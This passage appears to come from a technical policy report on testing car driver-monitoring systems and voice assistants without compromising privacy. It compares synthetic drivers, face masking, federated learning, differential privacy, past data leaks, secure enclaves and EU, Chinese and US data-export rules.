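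A carmaker also can't learn from simulations, however many it runs, what drivers really ask for or what share of their conversations are difficult. The assistant's failure rate depends heavily on that share. Based on the results of Negi and colleagues, if one in ten real conversations were as difficult as their deliberately awkward ones and the rest were like their ordinary simulations, the assistant would fail in about 26 per cent of conversations. If half were that difficult, it would fail in about 51 per cent.

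A carmaker could estimate that share without keeping recordings of anyone's voice. With the customer's consent, the car could sort each request into a category, such as navigation or music, and report only the totals. It could also count how often drivers repeat themselves or give up and press a button. Failures are easier to count for voice assistants than for distraction warnings, because a driver usually notices when an assistant fails and tries again.

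Category totals miss any kind of request that nobody thought to include, so someone has to read what drivers said to find it. If one in 1,000 requests is of a particular type, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. A carmaker could collect that many transcripts from consenting customers, remove names and addresses before anyone reads them, and delete them once its researchers have written invented versions for future tests.

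## Whether synthetic data, masked faces or training inside the car can replace raw recordings

Some engineers think synthetic data now lets developers test safety thoroughly without compromising drivers' privacy. Covering all 54 combinations of skin, eyelids, age and sex with volunteers would take 3,186 people. A rendering program could produce thousands of virtual drivers for every combination and show them all falling asleep at 130 km/h without endangering anyone. If the carmaker moved the camera, the program could render the whole set again from the new position. Because the drivers aren't real, nobody can refuse or withdraw consent, and nobody is harmed if the images are stolen.

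When developers need data from real people, these engineers suggest two options. Software can replace a driver's face with an invented one that keeps the original gaze and blinks. Or each car can train the model on board and send back only the changes to the model, so the video stays in the car.

Many advocates of synthetic data have a commercial interest in it. *Do not believe your eyes* (Edwards, 2023), a white paper from the supplier Seeing Machines, lists "No subject privacy issues" among the advantages of its partner Devant's virtual drivers. Biometric Update's *AI simulation firm debuts synthetic information to improve cars* reports a similar argument from Synthesis AI, which adds that filming real drivers can be dangerous. But a project description from FFG, Austria's research-funding agency, also concludes that developers must use simulated data, because collecting enough real data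 would cost too much and take too long. It adds that no existing simulation is good enough.

The case for replacing raw recordings is fairly strong for training but much weaker for the final test, which checks how the system treats real people.

### How to build a virtual driver

A character generator starts from three-dimensional scans of real faces. It computes an average face and the main patterns in which faces differ from it, and then builds a new face by mixing them:

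new face = average + *b*₁ × pattern 1 + *b*₂ × pattern 2 + …

The designer picks the numbers *b*, but the generated face stays within the range of the scanned faces. A generator built mostly from young people's scans will therefore not produce convincing old faces. Edwards warns that suppliers keep their scans secret, so a customer usually can't check them for bias in age, sex, height or ethnicity.

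Simulating skin tone in near-infrared images takes more than darkening the picture, because the light penetrates skin and scatters back out as a soft glow. In 2023 Edwards knew of no library of materials that correctly modelled common surfaces at these wavelengths. Every face generator that Seeing Machines had evaluated also used one fixed eyeball shape, although real eyeballs vary enough to affect gaze tracking.

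The designer controls the eyelids with a script. Wolter, Berrio Perez and Shan (2025), in *Blinking Beyond EAR*, animated a virtual head by setting the angle between its upper and lower eyelids in each image. They took the blink timing from published measurements of alert and drowsy people. A renderer then traces light from the lamps to the face and into the camera. For a realistic result, it must also add lens distortion and sensor noise.

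Synthetic images don't need to be labelled by hand, because the program that generates them also sets where the eyes are pointing. Cañas, Ortega and colleagues built a virtual cabin at Vicomtech partly because the institute's earlier driver recordings had taken hours to label by hand (*Virtual passengers for real car solutions*, 2022).

A dataset with more images is not necessarily more varied. Synthesis AI's *Open Dataset for Automotive ML Practitioners* has 1,000 images showing 500 different virtual people, each in visible and infrared light. One of the sets in *Towards In-Vehicle Multi-Task Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) has 10,000 images but relatively little diversity, because the images are frames from short videos.

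### From virtual drivers to real ones

Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues (2026), in *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation*, measured how well software trained on synthetic images interprets real ones. The software had to label every pixel of an infrared cabin picture as, for example, face, glasses or seat belt. The score is the overlap between the area the software marks and the correct area, as a percentage of the total area the two cover, averaged over all labels. A perfect score is 100.

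| Software | Trained on real images | Trained on synthetic images | Best result with adapted synthetic images | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 75.1 | 32.0 | 44.3 | 28 per cent |
| SegFormer | 81.7 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 25 per cent |
| Mask2Former | 82.9 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 20 per cent |

The synthetic training set had 3,501 images, nearly four times as many as the 924 in the real one. The researchers adapted the synthetic images by varying their textures and, for two of the three programs, also using an image generator to make them look more like infrared photographs. The generator was trained to produce this style using a few dozen real pictures, so this method still required some recordings.

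The comparison somewhat favours real data, because the real training and test images came from the same collection, and it doesn't measure gaze or drowsiness. Even so, the detailed results are discouraging for driver monitoring. Adaptation helped most with seats, which have a stable shape, but did little for faces and hair. Results for glasses improved with one program and worsened with another.

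Wolter and colleagues trained one drowsiness detector on synthetic video and another on real video. The first was 98 per cent accurate on synthetic video at 30 images a second, and the second was 80.4 per cent accurate at telling alert from drowsy people in real video. Neither figure measures how well training carries over from virtual drivers to real ones. The synthetic test also used only two three-minute videos of a single virtual head, while the real dataset covered 60 people.

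Seeing Machines has tried training models on synthetic data, but Edwards reports that they often failed to generalise to the real world, and that in 2023 the company still used only real data to develop its production technology. The admission is credible because the paper promotes the company's synthetic-data partner. Three months later, The Next Web (2023) reported that Seeing Machines would use Devant's simulations for both training and validation.

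Combining synthetic and real data is more promising than replacing real data with synthetic data. Smart Eye (2024), another supplier, sells its generator "as a complement to real-world video footage". *Weakly-Supervised Degree of Eye-Closeness Estimation* (2019) combined rendered faces, whose eyelids moved by known amounts, with infrared and colour recordings of 16 people.

### Why virtual drivers can't settle a safety test

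Suppose a developer renders 10,000 drivers with narrow eyes, and the system fails for 2 per cent of them. Write the failure rate for real people in group *g* as

*r*_g = *s*_g + *d*_g

where *s*_g is the rate for virtual drivers and *d*_g is the difference that imperfect rendering makes. Ten thousand virtual drivers pin down *s*_g very precisely but reveal nothing about *d*_g. If the true rate for real people is 12 per cent, rendering another million drivers will not uncover it. The difference may also vary between groups, for instance if the generator's scans included few people with narrow eyes. To measure it for a group, the developer has to test real people from that group. *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021) makes the general point that developers must check whether test results on synthetic data carry over to real data.

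Seeing Machines compared synthetic video with real video by filming a driver in infrared and giving a virtual driver the same head movements, gaze, eyelids and expressions. The synthetic video reproduced the eye tracker's performance in easy conditions, but it had too little noise for the company to accept it as validation data. Edwards says that synthetic pictures are usually too clean, so the errors they produce are too small. A developer who relied on them would tend to overestimate the system's safety.

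Paired recordings of this kind could still reduce the number of volunteers. If results for real people and their virtual copies have a correlation of *ρ*, and the developer can render unlimited further drivers from the same population, it needs about 1 − *ρ*² times as many real people for the same precision. A correlation of 0.8 would cut the number by almost two-thirds, while 0.3 would cut it by only 9 per cent. The developer would first need real people to measure the correlation.

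Virtual drivers are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes a method that generates cabin scenes to look for mistakes in AI models that describe images. Because the scenes are new, they can't already be in the model's training data, as public datasets may be. If a search of the 54 combinations found suspicious failures in five, a developer could recruit 59 people for each of those five, or 295 in all. But any fault in the other 49 that the renderer can't reproduce would go undetected.

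Wolter and colleagues' virtual head shows how synthetic data can help with testing. They knew its exact eyelid angle, which would have been hard to measure on a living face, so they could measure the error in their software's estimate. On average, the estimate was off by 4 degrees when the angle was 60 degrees, but by 18 degrees when the eyes were shut, which is when accuracy matters most for detecting drowsiness.

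In its dossier guidance, Euro NCAP doesn't mention synthetic data, but it asks for false alarms to be counted during natural driving, which a scripted virtual driver can't supply. But Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving* page lists a protocol for virtual testing, so the organization isn't opposed to simulation in general.

A virtual face that blends many scans will usually not be personal data, because it depicts no real person. That reasoning doesn't cover a copy of a particular volunteer, and the people whose faces or movements were used to build the generator still had to agree. Where Article 4a of the AI Act applies, gaps as large as those Stillger and colleagues found would help a developer show that synthetic data aren't good enough for correcting bias.

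### Changing the face but keeping the eyes

Blurring protects identity by destroying the details that a gaze tracker needs. *Practical Digital Disguises* (2022) tested blurring on videos of patients, using software that sorted gaze into nine directions. Even weak blurring removed all usable gaze information.

Replacing the face with another worked better. The software found a gaze direction in 54 per cent of the frames it considered, and where it found one, the direction matched the original 69 per cent of the time. A perfect gaze tracker tested on such clips would appear to be wrong in nearly a third of those frames, because the replacement had moved the eyes.

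The software had found a gaze direction in only 38 per cent of the original frames, so swapping faces added gaze directions to frames where none had been visible. *Practical Digital Disguises* suggests that the swap may give hidden eyes an average direction. In a car, this could make a driver whose eyes the camera can't see seem to be watching the road. Face-swapping software has improved since 2022, but developers would have to repeat this measurement before using it on driver data.

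Newer results on hiding identity are more encouraging. Muştu and Ekenel (2025), in *Assessing the Use of Face Swapping Methods as Face Anonymizers in Videos*, found that swapping hides identity effectively and gives consistent results from one frame to the next. Consistency matters for blinks, which last only a few frames. The replacement should be an invented face, because using a real person's face compromises that person too (*Disguise without Disruption*, 2023). They might then appear in a dataset of drowsy drivers.

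Another approach is to filter video so that only outlines remain. *Identity masking effectiveness and gesture recognition* (2023) tested this on short, low-resolution videos of drivers. The filter made the drivers harder to identify, even with an enlarged view of the eye region added. Such clips could help a developer study head turns or phone use, but they are a poor test of a production gaze tracker, which works on ordinary infrared images.

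Any masking program will also miss some faces. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) protected 97.8 per cent of the faces in a set of street scenes, the best result among the methods they compared. On their own recordings, their method protected 97.1 per cent and a rival called EgoBlur 42.7 per cent. If a program had a 2.2 per cent chance of missing the driver's face in each frame, independently of the others, a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second would show the real face in about seven of its 300 frames, and only about one clip in 800 would never show it. In practice, misses would probably cluster in fewer clips, and a driver's face is larger and easier to find than a pedestrian's, but one clear frame is enough to recognise someone.

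Masking can also make a clip less useful for testing. If the new face has average eyelids and no scars, the clip no longer shows whether the system works for people with narrow eyes or scars. Keeping those traits, however, preserves some of what makes the driver recognisable. Even a perfect mask leaves the driver's gaze pattern, which can help to identify people, and the time and place of the trip.

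### Changing the voice but keeping the words

Voice-masking software usually separates what someone says from how they sound. It extracts the speech sounds and the pitch, replaces the numerical profile of the speaker's voice with an invented one, and generates new audio. Developers then test whether speech recognition software still recognizes the words correctly and whether speaker recognition software can still match the new recording to the person.

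Even after a speaker's voice is changed, the words can identify people. A request for directions to Mr Bergheim, for example, still names him. Voice masking is therefore better suited to recordings of volunteers reading prepared requests than to recordings of customers' conversations.

Strong masking also removes much of the information needed to test for fairness. If it replaces a regional accent with a standard one, the recording can no longer be used to test whether the assistant understands that accent. If the masking program misrecognizes speech, it may also generate the wrong words, which would most harm the speakers for whom speech recognition already works worst.

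Fully synthetic speech requires no conversation with a real customer. A developer can have a program speak the same request in hundreds of voices, add recorded car noise, and check whether the assistant responds. This is a good way to catch faults introduced by a software update. Like virtual faces, though, synthetic speech can't establish an error rate for a particular group of people, such as those with a certain accent, because the program's version of the accent may be clearer than real speech or differ from it in other ways. A synthetic voice that imitates a real person also raises the privacy problem again.

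### Training the model inside the car

In federated learning, a company sends its current model to many cars. Each car improves its copy using its own recordings and sends back the changes. The company averages them and sends out the new model. In the usual method, a car with more examples counts for more:

*w*_new = *w*_old + Σ (*n*_k / *n*) × Δ_k

*w* is the set of model parameters, Δ_k is the change to them that car *k* computes, *n*_k is its number of examples, and *n* is the total number of examples.

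Suppose three cars train a shared model that has a single number, currently 0.50. Car A's 100 examples would raise it by 0.10, Car B's 100 would raise it by 0.04, and Car C's 800 would lower it by 0.02. If each car is weighted by its number of examples, the change is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.04 − 0.8 × 0.02 = −0.002, so the new value is 0.498. The value falls even though two of the three drivers needed a higher one, because the third drives the most and supplied 80% of the examples. If every car counted equally, the new value would be 0.54. The choice of weights therefore affects which drivers the model works best for, but a driver with an unusual face has little influence under either rule if there are a million other cars.

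In *SecureDrive-FL*, Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues (2026) tested federated learning on more than 50,000 images of ten kinds of behaviour, such as texting, drinking and safe driving. They simulated six participants on one computer, each with images of three to five drivers, and averaged the participants' changes to the model over 120 rounds. The model reached 93.8 per cent accuracy. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) describes an earlier drowsiness detector that performed about as well as centrally trained ones, even though the participants' data differed greatly.

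*FedADAS* (Mujtaba, Radchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for cars to learn to recognise yawns without exchanging model updates. Each car runs its own model on a shared public set of examples and sends only the probability the model assigns to each answer. The other cars train their models on these probabilities. In experiments with up to 115 participants, this cut the amount of data sent by a factor of up to 9,974, but someone still has to record the public examples.

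The training examples in Gül and colleagues' experiment came with labels, but nobody labels the recordings in a customer's car. The driver could press a button after a false alarm or rate their own sleepiness at the end of a trip, but few would do so reliably. The car could use the model's own judgments as labels, but this would reinforce the model's mistakes. If the model missed a driver looking at the floor, the car would label the clip as attentive driving, and training on it would make the model more likely to miss similar cases. Federated learning is therefore better suited to tasks where the car can later observe the correct answer, such as predicting which button a driver will press, than to detecting distraction and drowsiness.

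The closed-loop rule is a further obstacle to in-car training for the EU's two mandatory warnings, because the car has to keep clips until it trains on them. A separate system using the same camera might avoid this, but the company would still need the driver's consent to read the model changes. In Illinois, a carmaker could argue that it never possesses the face data. That defence looks weaker than Hyundai's, because the carmaker decides what the car does with the images.

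### What model changes reveal

A model change can give away the picture that produced it. Consider a simple model whose first layer multiplies every pixel of an image *x* by a set of weights *W* and adds constants *b*, so that its output is *y* = *Wx* + *b*. If *L* is the error that training tries to reduce, then

∂*L*/∂*W* = (∂*L*/∂*y*) *x*ᵀ and ∂*L*/∂*b* = ∂*L*/∂*y*

Anyone who receives both results can divide the first by the second and recover the image pixel by pixel. Larger models and batches of many images make this harder, but Gül and colleagues cite research in which attackers often reconstructed training examples from such changes to the model. Encryption can prevent eavesdropping and let a server add up the changes without reading each one, but the finished model can still reveal something about its training data.

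Differential privacy limits this leakage by capping the influence of each example and adding random noise. Its strength is set by a number, ε. Adding or removing one example can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, which gives real protection. But the same noise distorts results for small groups more than for large ones. If a company publishes the number of drivers for whom a system failed, the standard noise for ε = 1 typically shifts the count by about 1.4. That changes the failure rate by 0.14 percentage points in a group of 1,000 drivers, but by 14 points in a group of ten. In training, the cap adds to the problem because a face that the model misreads tends to produce a large correction, and the cap reduces large corrections most.

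In Gül and colleagues' experiment, differential privacy reduced accuracy from 93.8 to 80.0 per cent and made training 23 times slower. They don't report accuracy by demographic group, so it isn't clear which groups were most affected. The formal privacy guarantee was also weak. Over all 120 rounds, ε was about 49, which allows one image to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of more than 10²¹. The noise may still hinder practical attacks, but a company couldn't use that figure to promise drivers privacy. The method also limited the influence of each image rather than each driver, and one driver may contribute thousands of images.

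Keeping the recordings in the cars also prevents the company from checking them. When two of the six simulated participants sent deliberately harmful changes, the accuracy of ordinary federated learning fell to 10.4 per cent, no better than guessing. Discarding extreme values before averaging restored it to 91.4 per cent. But that defence could disadvantage unusual drivers, because the changes from the car of a driver with one eye may look as extreme as an attacker's.

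### Sensors that see less

Radar measures movement and distance. It can detect that someone is in the seat and measure their breathing without producing a picture of their face. But it can't follow their gaze, and a breathing record may count as health data. A thermal camera records heat instead of reflected light, so it works in darkness and reveals less facial detail, but glasses block the heat radiation it measures and hide the wearer's eyes. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel. It captures blinks very quickly and shows little of a still face, but software can often rebuild a recognisable picture from the changes.

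Another option is to keep only the occupants' body poses. Fraunhofer IOSB has software that reduces each occupant to a three-dimensional pose and infers what they are doing. A pose can show that a driver is reaching into the back seat, but not that their eyes are looking down at a phone.

Euro NCAP calls a glance an "owl" movement if the head turns and a "lizard" movement if mainly the eyes move. Under its scoring, a car that detected only head turns and leaning could earn at most 5 of the 15 points for distraction. It would get none of the five for phone use, because even the basic phone test includes lizard glances. Less revealing sensors can support a camera, for example by confirming that a driver with closed eyes is still breathing normally, but they can't do its main job.

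### Exporting only error counts

The least intrusive proposal leaves all recordings in the car and exports only the number of errors. The overall error rate can't show whom the system fails, because it is a weighted average:

*e* = Σ *p*_g × *e*_g

where *p*_g is group *g*'s share of drivers and *e*_g is its error rate. An overall rate of 5 per cent could mean 5 per cent in every group. It could also mean no errors for nine-tenths of drivers and 50 per cent for the remaining tenth. A million more reports of the total would not tell these cases apart.

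Each report therefore needs a group label. If the driver supplies the label, the company is collecting special-category data. If the car infers it from the driver's face, the car is processing the same sensitive information without the driver being asked, and the label may be wrong most often for the faces the car already misreads.

An old survey technique can hide individual answers. The driver tells the car whether they belong to a group, and the car flips a virtual coin. On heads it records the true answer, and on tails it records yes or no at random. The record is then right three times in four, so no single record proves what the driver answered. Suppose one driver in ten belongs to the group, and the system fails for 20 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. The company would see failures in 8.75 per cent of the cars recorded as "yes" and about 5.5 per cent of those recorded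 as "no". Because it knows how often the records are wrong, it can calculate the true rates. It needs data from many more cars, though, because only a quarter of those recorded as "yes" really belong to the group. Drivers also still have to trust the car with the true answer.

The car also can't tell which of its alarms were false or which distractions it missed. A volunteer panel with a second camera in each car is a simpler way to solve both problems. Participants state their group with explicit consent, and once someone has reviewed the video, only the results need to leave the car.

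### The techniques compared

The last column describes EU law. Even when an output isn't personal data, a company generally needs consent to read it from a customer's car.

| Technique | Use for training | Use for testing | What still leaves the car | Legal status of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual drivers | Good for adding rare cases; poor alone | Finds faults; can't give real error rates | Nothing | Usually not personal data, unless it copies a real person |
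| Synthetic speech | Good for adding voices and noise | Catches faults after updates; can't give error rates for real accents | Nothing | Usually not personal data, unless it imitates a real person |
| Masked faces | Good for head and body movement; uncertain for gaze | Weak, because masking can move the eyes or remove unusual traits | Altered video | Personal data while anyone could identify the driver |
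| Masked voices | Good for prepared requests | Weak for accents | Altered speech | Often personal data, because the words remain |
| Federated learning | Good if the car can obtain labels | Each car can test itself only with correct labels | Model changes | Personal data if the changes can reveal a driver |
| Federated learning with differential privacy | Less accurate, probably most of all for small groups | Same limits, with more noise | Noisy model changes | Depends on how strong the protection is |
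| Radar, thermal and event cameras | Good for breathing, presence or blinks | Can't replace tests of gaze | Sensor data, if the company collects them | Personal data if linked to a driver; possibly health data |
| Error counts | Little use | Good for trends; needs labels to compare groups | Totals, perhaps with a group label | Personal data for a single car; usually anonymous when combined across many |

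## Whether stored recordings can be kept safe and moved across borders

Virtual drivers and masked faces can reduce the number of recordings a developer needs, but the final test still depends on video of real people, which someone has to store. Companies have lost control of recordings and location data from cars, often through carelessness. Keeping a test set in a locked research facility could prevent most such failures. Export rules would still apply, because Europe, China and the United States all regulate who may view data from abroad as well as who may copy it.

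### What has leaked so far

Some Tesla employees privately shared sensitive images from customers' cars between 2019 and 2022, according to the Reuters investigation *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (Stecklow, Jin and Cunningham, 2023). Fortune (2023) reports that Reuters interviewed nine former employees, who described a clip of a naked man approaching a car and views into customers' garages. Those scenes would have come from the cars' outside cameras, not the cabin camera.

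Reuters didn't see the clips that Tesla employees allegedly shared and couldn't establish how many people were involved, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom, and some former employees had only seen colleagues share clips for work. Tesla had told customers that recordings were anonymous, but several former employees said a company program could show where a clip was filmed (IAPP, *Former Tesla employees allege they circulated videos of customers*). A Tesla owner filed a proposed class action the day after the Reuters report (Mollman, 2023, *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations*).

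Tesla employed hundreds of people to label images for its driving software. Developers of driver monitoring systems also need labellers. Encryption doesn't protect drivers from these workers, who have to watch the recordings to do their job.

Two other cases did involve cabins. In 2025 a hacker took terabytes of video from Nexar, which makes dashcams and sells blurred images from them. 404 Media's *This Company Turns Dashcams into Virtual CCTV Cameras. Then Hackers Got In* describes footage of a parent soothing a baby and someone on a video call, both apparently unaware that an outsider might be watching. The hacker said getting in took about two hours, according to Malwarebytes' *Nexar dashcam video database hacked*.

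In July 2023, footage of drivers from the Netradyne cameras in Amazon's delivery vans appeared online, according to a news story reproduced in techyes' *Amazon's in-van surveillance footage of delivery drivers is leaking online*. Amazon's policy was to keep such footage on a secure portal, so either someone with access copied it or the portal failed.

The largest exposure involved data on about 800,000 electric cars, but no cabin recordings. Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, left the data open to outsiders by misconfiguring two applications. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, alerted Cariad on 26 November 2024, according to Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks*. The data included precise locations for about 460,000 cars, accurate to 10 centimetres for VW and Seat models (PPC Land's *VW software subsidiary exposes data of 800,000 electric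 vehicles*). Motor1's *Electric car location data leaked* reports that 35 of the cars belonged to the Hamburg police, and that Cariad quickly fixed the fault.

Similar mistakes have continued. In early 2026 two security researchers broke into the servers of two carmakers and found that they could unlock any of the companies' connected cars and start the engines. According to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*, the failures included administrator passwords written into software where users could see them. The companies have since fixed the flaws. The reported danger was to the cars, not recordings, but a company that handles passwords this way is unlikely to protect video any better.

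None of these cases involved a driver-monitoring test set, so they are better evidence of how such recordings could leak than of how often they do.

### Why a stolen face is worse than a stolen password

A driver can't change her face the way she can change a leaked password. *Fingerprints & Other Biometrics*, an old FBI web page, makes the same point about fingerprints, which stay the same over time. Faces and voices change with age, but usually too slowly to make a stolen recording useless.

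Biometric templates are also harder to store safely than passwords. A well-run website stores only a scrambled value for each password, which is always the same for the same password and is very hard to reverse. Ordinary scrambling doesn't work for faces, because two pictures of one person are never identical and the slightest difference would produce a completely different value. A car that recognises its driver therefore needs measurements it can compare approximately, and a thief may be able to use those measurements to find the same person in another database.

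Engineers can partly protect biometric templates by distorting each one with a secret key. If thieves steal a template, the company cancels it and issues another with a new key. This doesn't help if the thieves have the original video, because any face-recognition program, including one written years later, can compute a new template from it. Thieves can also use a stolen voice recording to imitate the speaker.

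A driver-monitoring dataset reveals more than drivers' faces, which for most people are already online. It may record that a driver was falling asleep at eight in the morning, what her pulse was and where she was driving. A developer can reduce the damage from a leak by storing the sleepiness scores, routes and names separately from the video.

### Why test recordings stay in storage for years

A developer has to test this year's software and last year's on the same recordings to know which is better. With new drivers, a better score might only mean that their eyes were easier to track. A developer can replace old training clips with newer ones, but a test set is most useful if it stays unchanged.

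The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), an American study of everyday driving, planned from the start to keep its recordings for decades. It recorded more than 3,500 volunteers aged 16 to 98 in six states, most of them for one to two years, according to *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* from the Transportation Research Board, which helps run the programme. The ethics boards allowed the researchers to keep identifying data for decades because an earlier crash study, published in 1977, had proved useful for more than 30 years (National Academies' *Human Subjects Protections*). The original recordings must be destroyed 30 to 40 years after collection ended, depending on the type of data.

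The longer recordings are kept, the greater the chance of a breach. If the chance of a breach is *q* each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*. With an illustrative *q* of 1 per cent, that is about 3 per cent over three years and 33 per cent over 40. A test set should be easier to protect than a training set because engineers use it less often. They can keep it on a computer with no internet connection, which would be impractical for training clips that hundreds of labellers open every day.

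### Letting researchers watch without copying

SHRP 2's main safeguard is a secure data enclave, a room where researchers can study identifying data but can't copy or remove them. TRB's *SHRP 2 Safety Data, Update 6* lists the data that researchers may see only in an enclave, including video of the driver's face, complete GPS traces of trips, and unaltered video of the road during a crash. When TRB wrote the update, the only physical enclave was at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in Blacksburg, and TRB was helping to develop a remote version.

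Researchers need a data licence and approval from their own institution's ethics board to use the enclave. The programme also has a federal certificate of confidentiality. According to the consent form reproduced by the National Academies, even a court subpoena cannot force the researchers to reveal who took part. A carmaker's own collection would not ordinarily have that protection.

An enclave would make Tesla-style sharing much harder, because the video never leaves the room. It also keeps face video off the kind of cloud storage that Cariad left open. But working in an enclave is slow. The FHWA, the US highway agency, explains that researchers have to travel to see the faces. They must also book time in the enclave and may have to pay for it. That may be acceptable for a test that takes a week, but not for labelling thousands of hours of training video.

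For testing, the researchers may not need to see the faces. They can pay staff to run an algorithm in the enclave and export the results, according to TRB's *How do I get access to the Safety Data?*. A supplier could test its eye tracker the same way if it trusted the enclave's staff with its software. People would still have to watch some clips to label them and to find out why the software failed.

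This arrangement helps safety as well as privacy, because a supplier can't train its software on test clips it has never received. The supplier could still submit many versions and report only the best result. If a system fails for 5 per cent of drivers, one version has about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score on a test of 59 people. If the supplier submitted 20 such versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would score perfectly would be about 63 per cent. Real versions tend to fail on the same faces, so the true figure would be lower, but the enclave's operator should still limit attempts and publish how many each supplier made.

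Reproducing a result is harder than with a public dataset. A second team needs its own licence and approvals, and the first team usually has to return or destroy its original data two years after its project ends. But everyone who uses the enclave works from the same master copy. After some participants were removed from the DMD, its makers could do little to check that hundreds of researchers had deleted their copies. An enclave's operator can delete a participant's data once, give the remaining data a new version number and tell researchers which results came from the old version.

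### Three sets of export rules

Giving people abroad access to recordings through a remote enclave can still fall under cross-border transfer rules. China's export guidelines for automotive data, published on 3 February 2026, treat access from abroad as an export even if the data remain on a Chinese server (Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*). European authorities take the same view under the GDPR. The American rule on bulk sensitive data also covers access, so sharing a screen can be enough to trigger it.

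| Rules | Destinations covered | When they apply | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Countries outside the European Economic Area | From the first driver | Rely on an EU decision that the destination protects data adequately, or use approved contract clauses and check that local law won't defeat them |
| China's guidelines | Anywhere outside mainland China | From the first driver for sensitive data such as cabin video | Under 10,000 people a year: standard contract or certification. From 10,000 people, or for any "important data": government security assessment |
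| US bulk-data rule | China and other "countries of concern" | More than 1,000 people for biometric identifiers; more than 10,000 for health data | Not sell the data there; meet security requirements before giving staff, suppliers or investors there access |

The GDPR also permits some transfers with a person's explicit consent, after they have been told the risks, but authorities regard this as an exception for occasional use. Transfers to China are difficult because the EU has made no adequacy decision for it, and a company relying on contract clauses has to consider whether the Chinese government could demand the recordings. Geopolitechs notes that the EU and China are not formally negotiating over personal data, and that even battery readings linked to a vehicle identification number may need GDPR safeguards before engineers in China can receive them.

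China's rules restrict a small cabin study less than their reputation suggests. DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026) reports that personal data on more than 100,000 people no longer count as important data merely because of the number. *行稳致远* (2026), by 段, 王 and colleagues for the law firm Han Kun, lists the categories of important data, with one for images from outside the car but none for cabin video. The list has a catch-all clause, so a supplier can't be certain that cabin video is exempt.

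The road camera is a bigger problem. Researchers often film the road as well as the driver to know what the driver was looking at. According to 段 and colleagues, footage from outside the car can become important data if it shows a face at least 32 pixels across, or if the collection includes at least 2,000 hours of raw images. Confirming Euro NCAP's suggested false-alarm rate for an unresponsive driver takes 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm. A Chinese study that filmed the road for all 3,000 hours would exceed the 2,000-hour threshold.

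The guidelines also require record-keeping that creates new copies of the data they protect. A company that sends automotive data directly abroad must keep a full record of the network traffic for a week and samples for at least a month, in a form that allows inspection of the contents. If the company exports a clip of a driver's face, the recorded traffic may contain the face too. The company must also keep the transfer logs for three years.

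The American rule defines biometric identifiers as features "used to recognize or verify the identity of an individual", including facial images and voiceprints "enrolled in a biometric system" (Code of Federal Regulations' *Biometric identifiers* (2025)). A video that a supplier uses only to measure gaze arguably falls outside this definition. But the Justice Department refused to limit the definition to processed data, because a foreign government could acquire raw recordings and process them itself (Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025)). A cautious supplier would therefore count every driver whose face is in the dataset.

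The regulation covers pulse recordings as health data, even without names. If a dataset combines them with biometric identifiers, the lower threshold of 1,000 people applies to the combined data, according to DOJ's *Title 28*, an unofficial copy of the regulation. The count covers the previous 12 months, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by sending several small batches.

### One test set from three countries

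Suppose a supplier in Munich has laboratories in Shanghai and Detroit. It records 177 volunteers in each of the three countries, enough for 59 from each skin band and, with careful recruitment, 59 from each eyelid band. It wants to store the recordings of all 531 people in Munich as one test set.

The German recordings are already in Germany. The supplier can move the American recordings there without triggering the US bulk-data rule, because Germany isn't a country of concern and 177 people is well below the thresholds for biometric identifiers and health data. The Chinese recordings are sensitive but involve far fewer than 10,000 people, so the supplier can export them with the volunteers' separate consent, an impact assessment, and either certification or a standard contract filed with the authorities. It should leave the road video out of the transfer.

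The supplier may pool the cabin video from all three countries in Munich, but engineers in Shanghai can't freely watch it. Showing them video of a German driver would be a transfer to China under the GDPR. Showing them video of a Chinese driver would be one too, because the Munich company now holds that recording under European law. The engineers can instead send their software to Munich and receive the scores.

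If the long drives used to measure false alarms in China include 3,000 hours of road video, the supplier should test the software in Shanghai and export only the number of false alarms and the hours driven. Sending the footage abroad would probably require a security assessment, which the supplier might not pass.

A much larger study, testing all 54 combinations of traits, would need 3,186 people in each country. If their recordings count as biometric identifiers, the supplier could no longer sell the American recordings to a Chinese company, and its Shanghai staff could access them only under the US security requirements. The Chinese recordings would still fall below the 10,000-person threshold if the exporter sent no other sensitive data abroad that year.

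If the supplier prefers to avoid these transfers altogether, it can keep each country's video in a local enclave, run the same version of the software in all three and combine the counts. For group *g*, the overall failure rate is

*r*_g = Σ *f*_cg / Σ *n*_cg

where *n*_cg is the number of people tested in country *c* and *f*_cg is the number for whom the system failed. This gives exactly the same rate as putting the videos on one server, provided that the laboratories label events in the same way. To check that they do, each laboratory could label the same clips of virtual drivers, which can cross borders without revealing a real person.

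Suppose the system fails for none of 20 people with narrow eyelid gaps in Germany, one of 20 in the United States and six of 60 in China. The failure rate is 7 per cent overall and 10 per cent in China, but the difference between countries might be due to chance. If the true rate were 10 per cent everywhere, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance of at most one failure among the 40 people tested in Germany and the United States.

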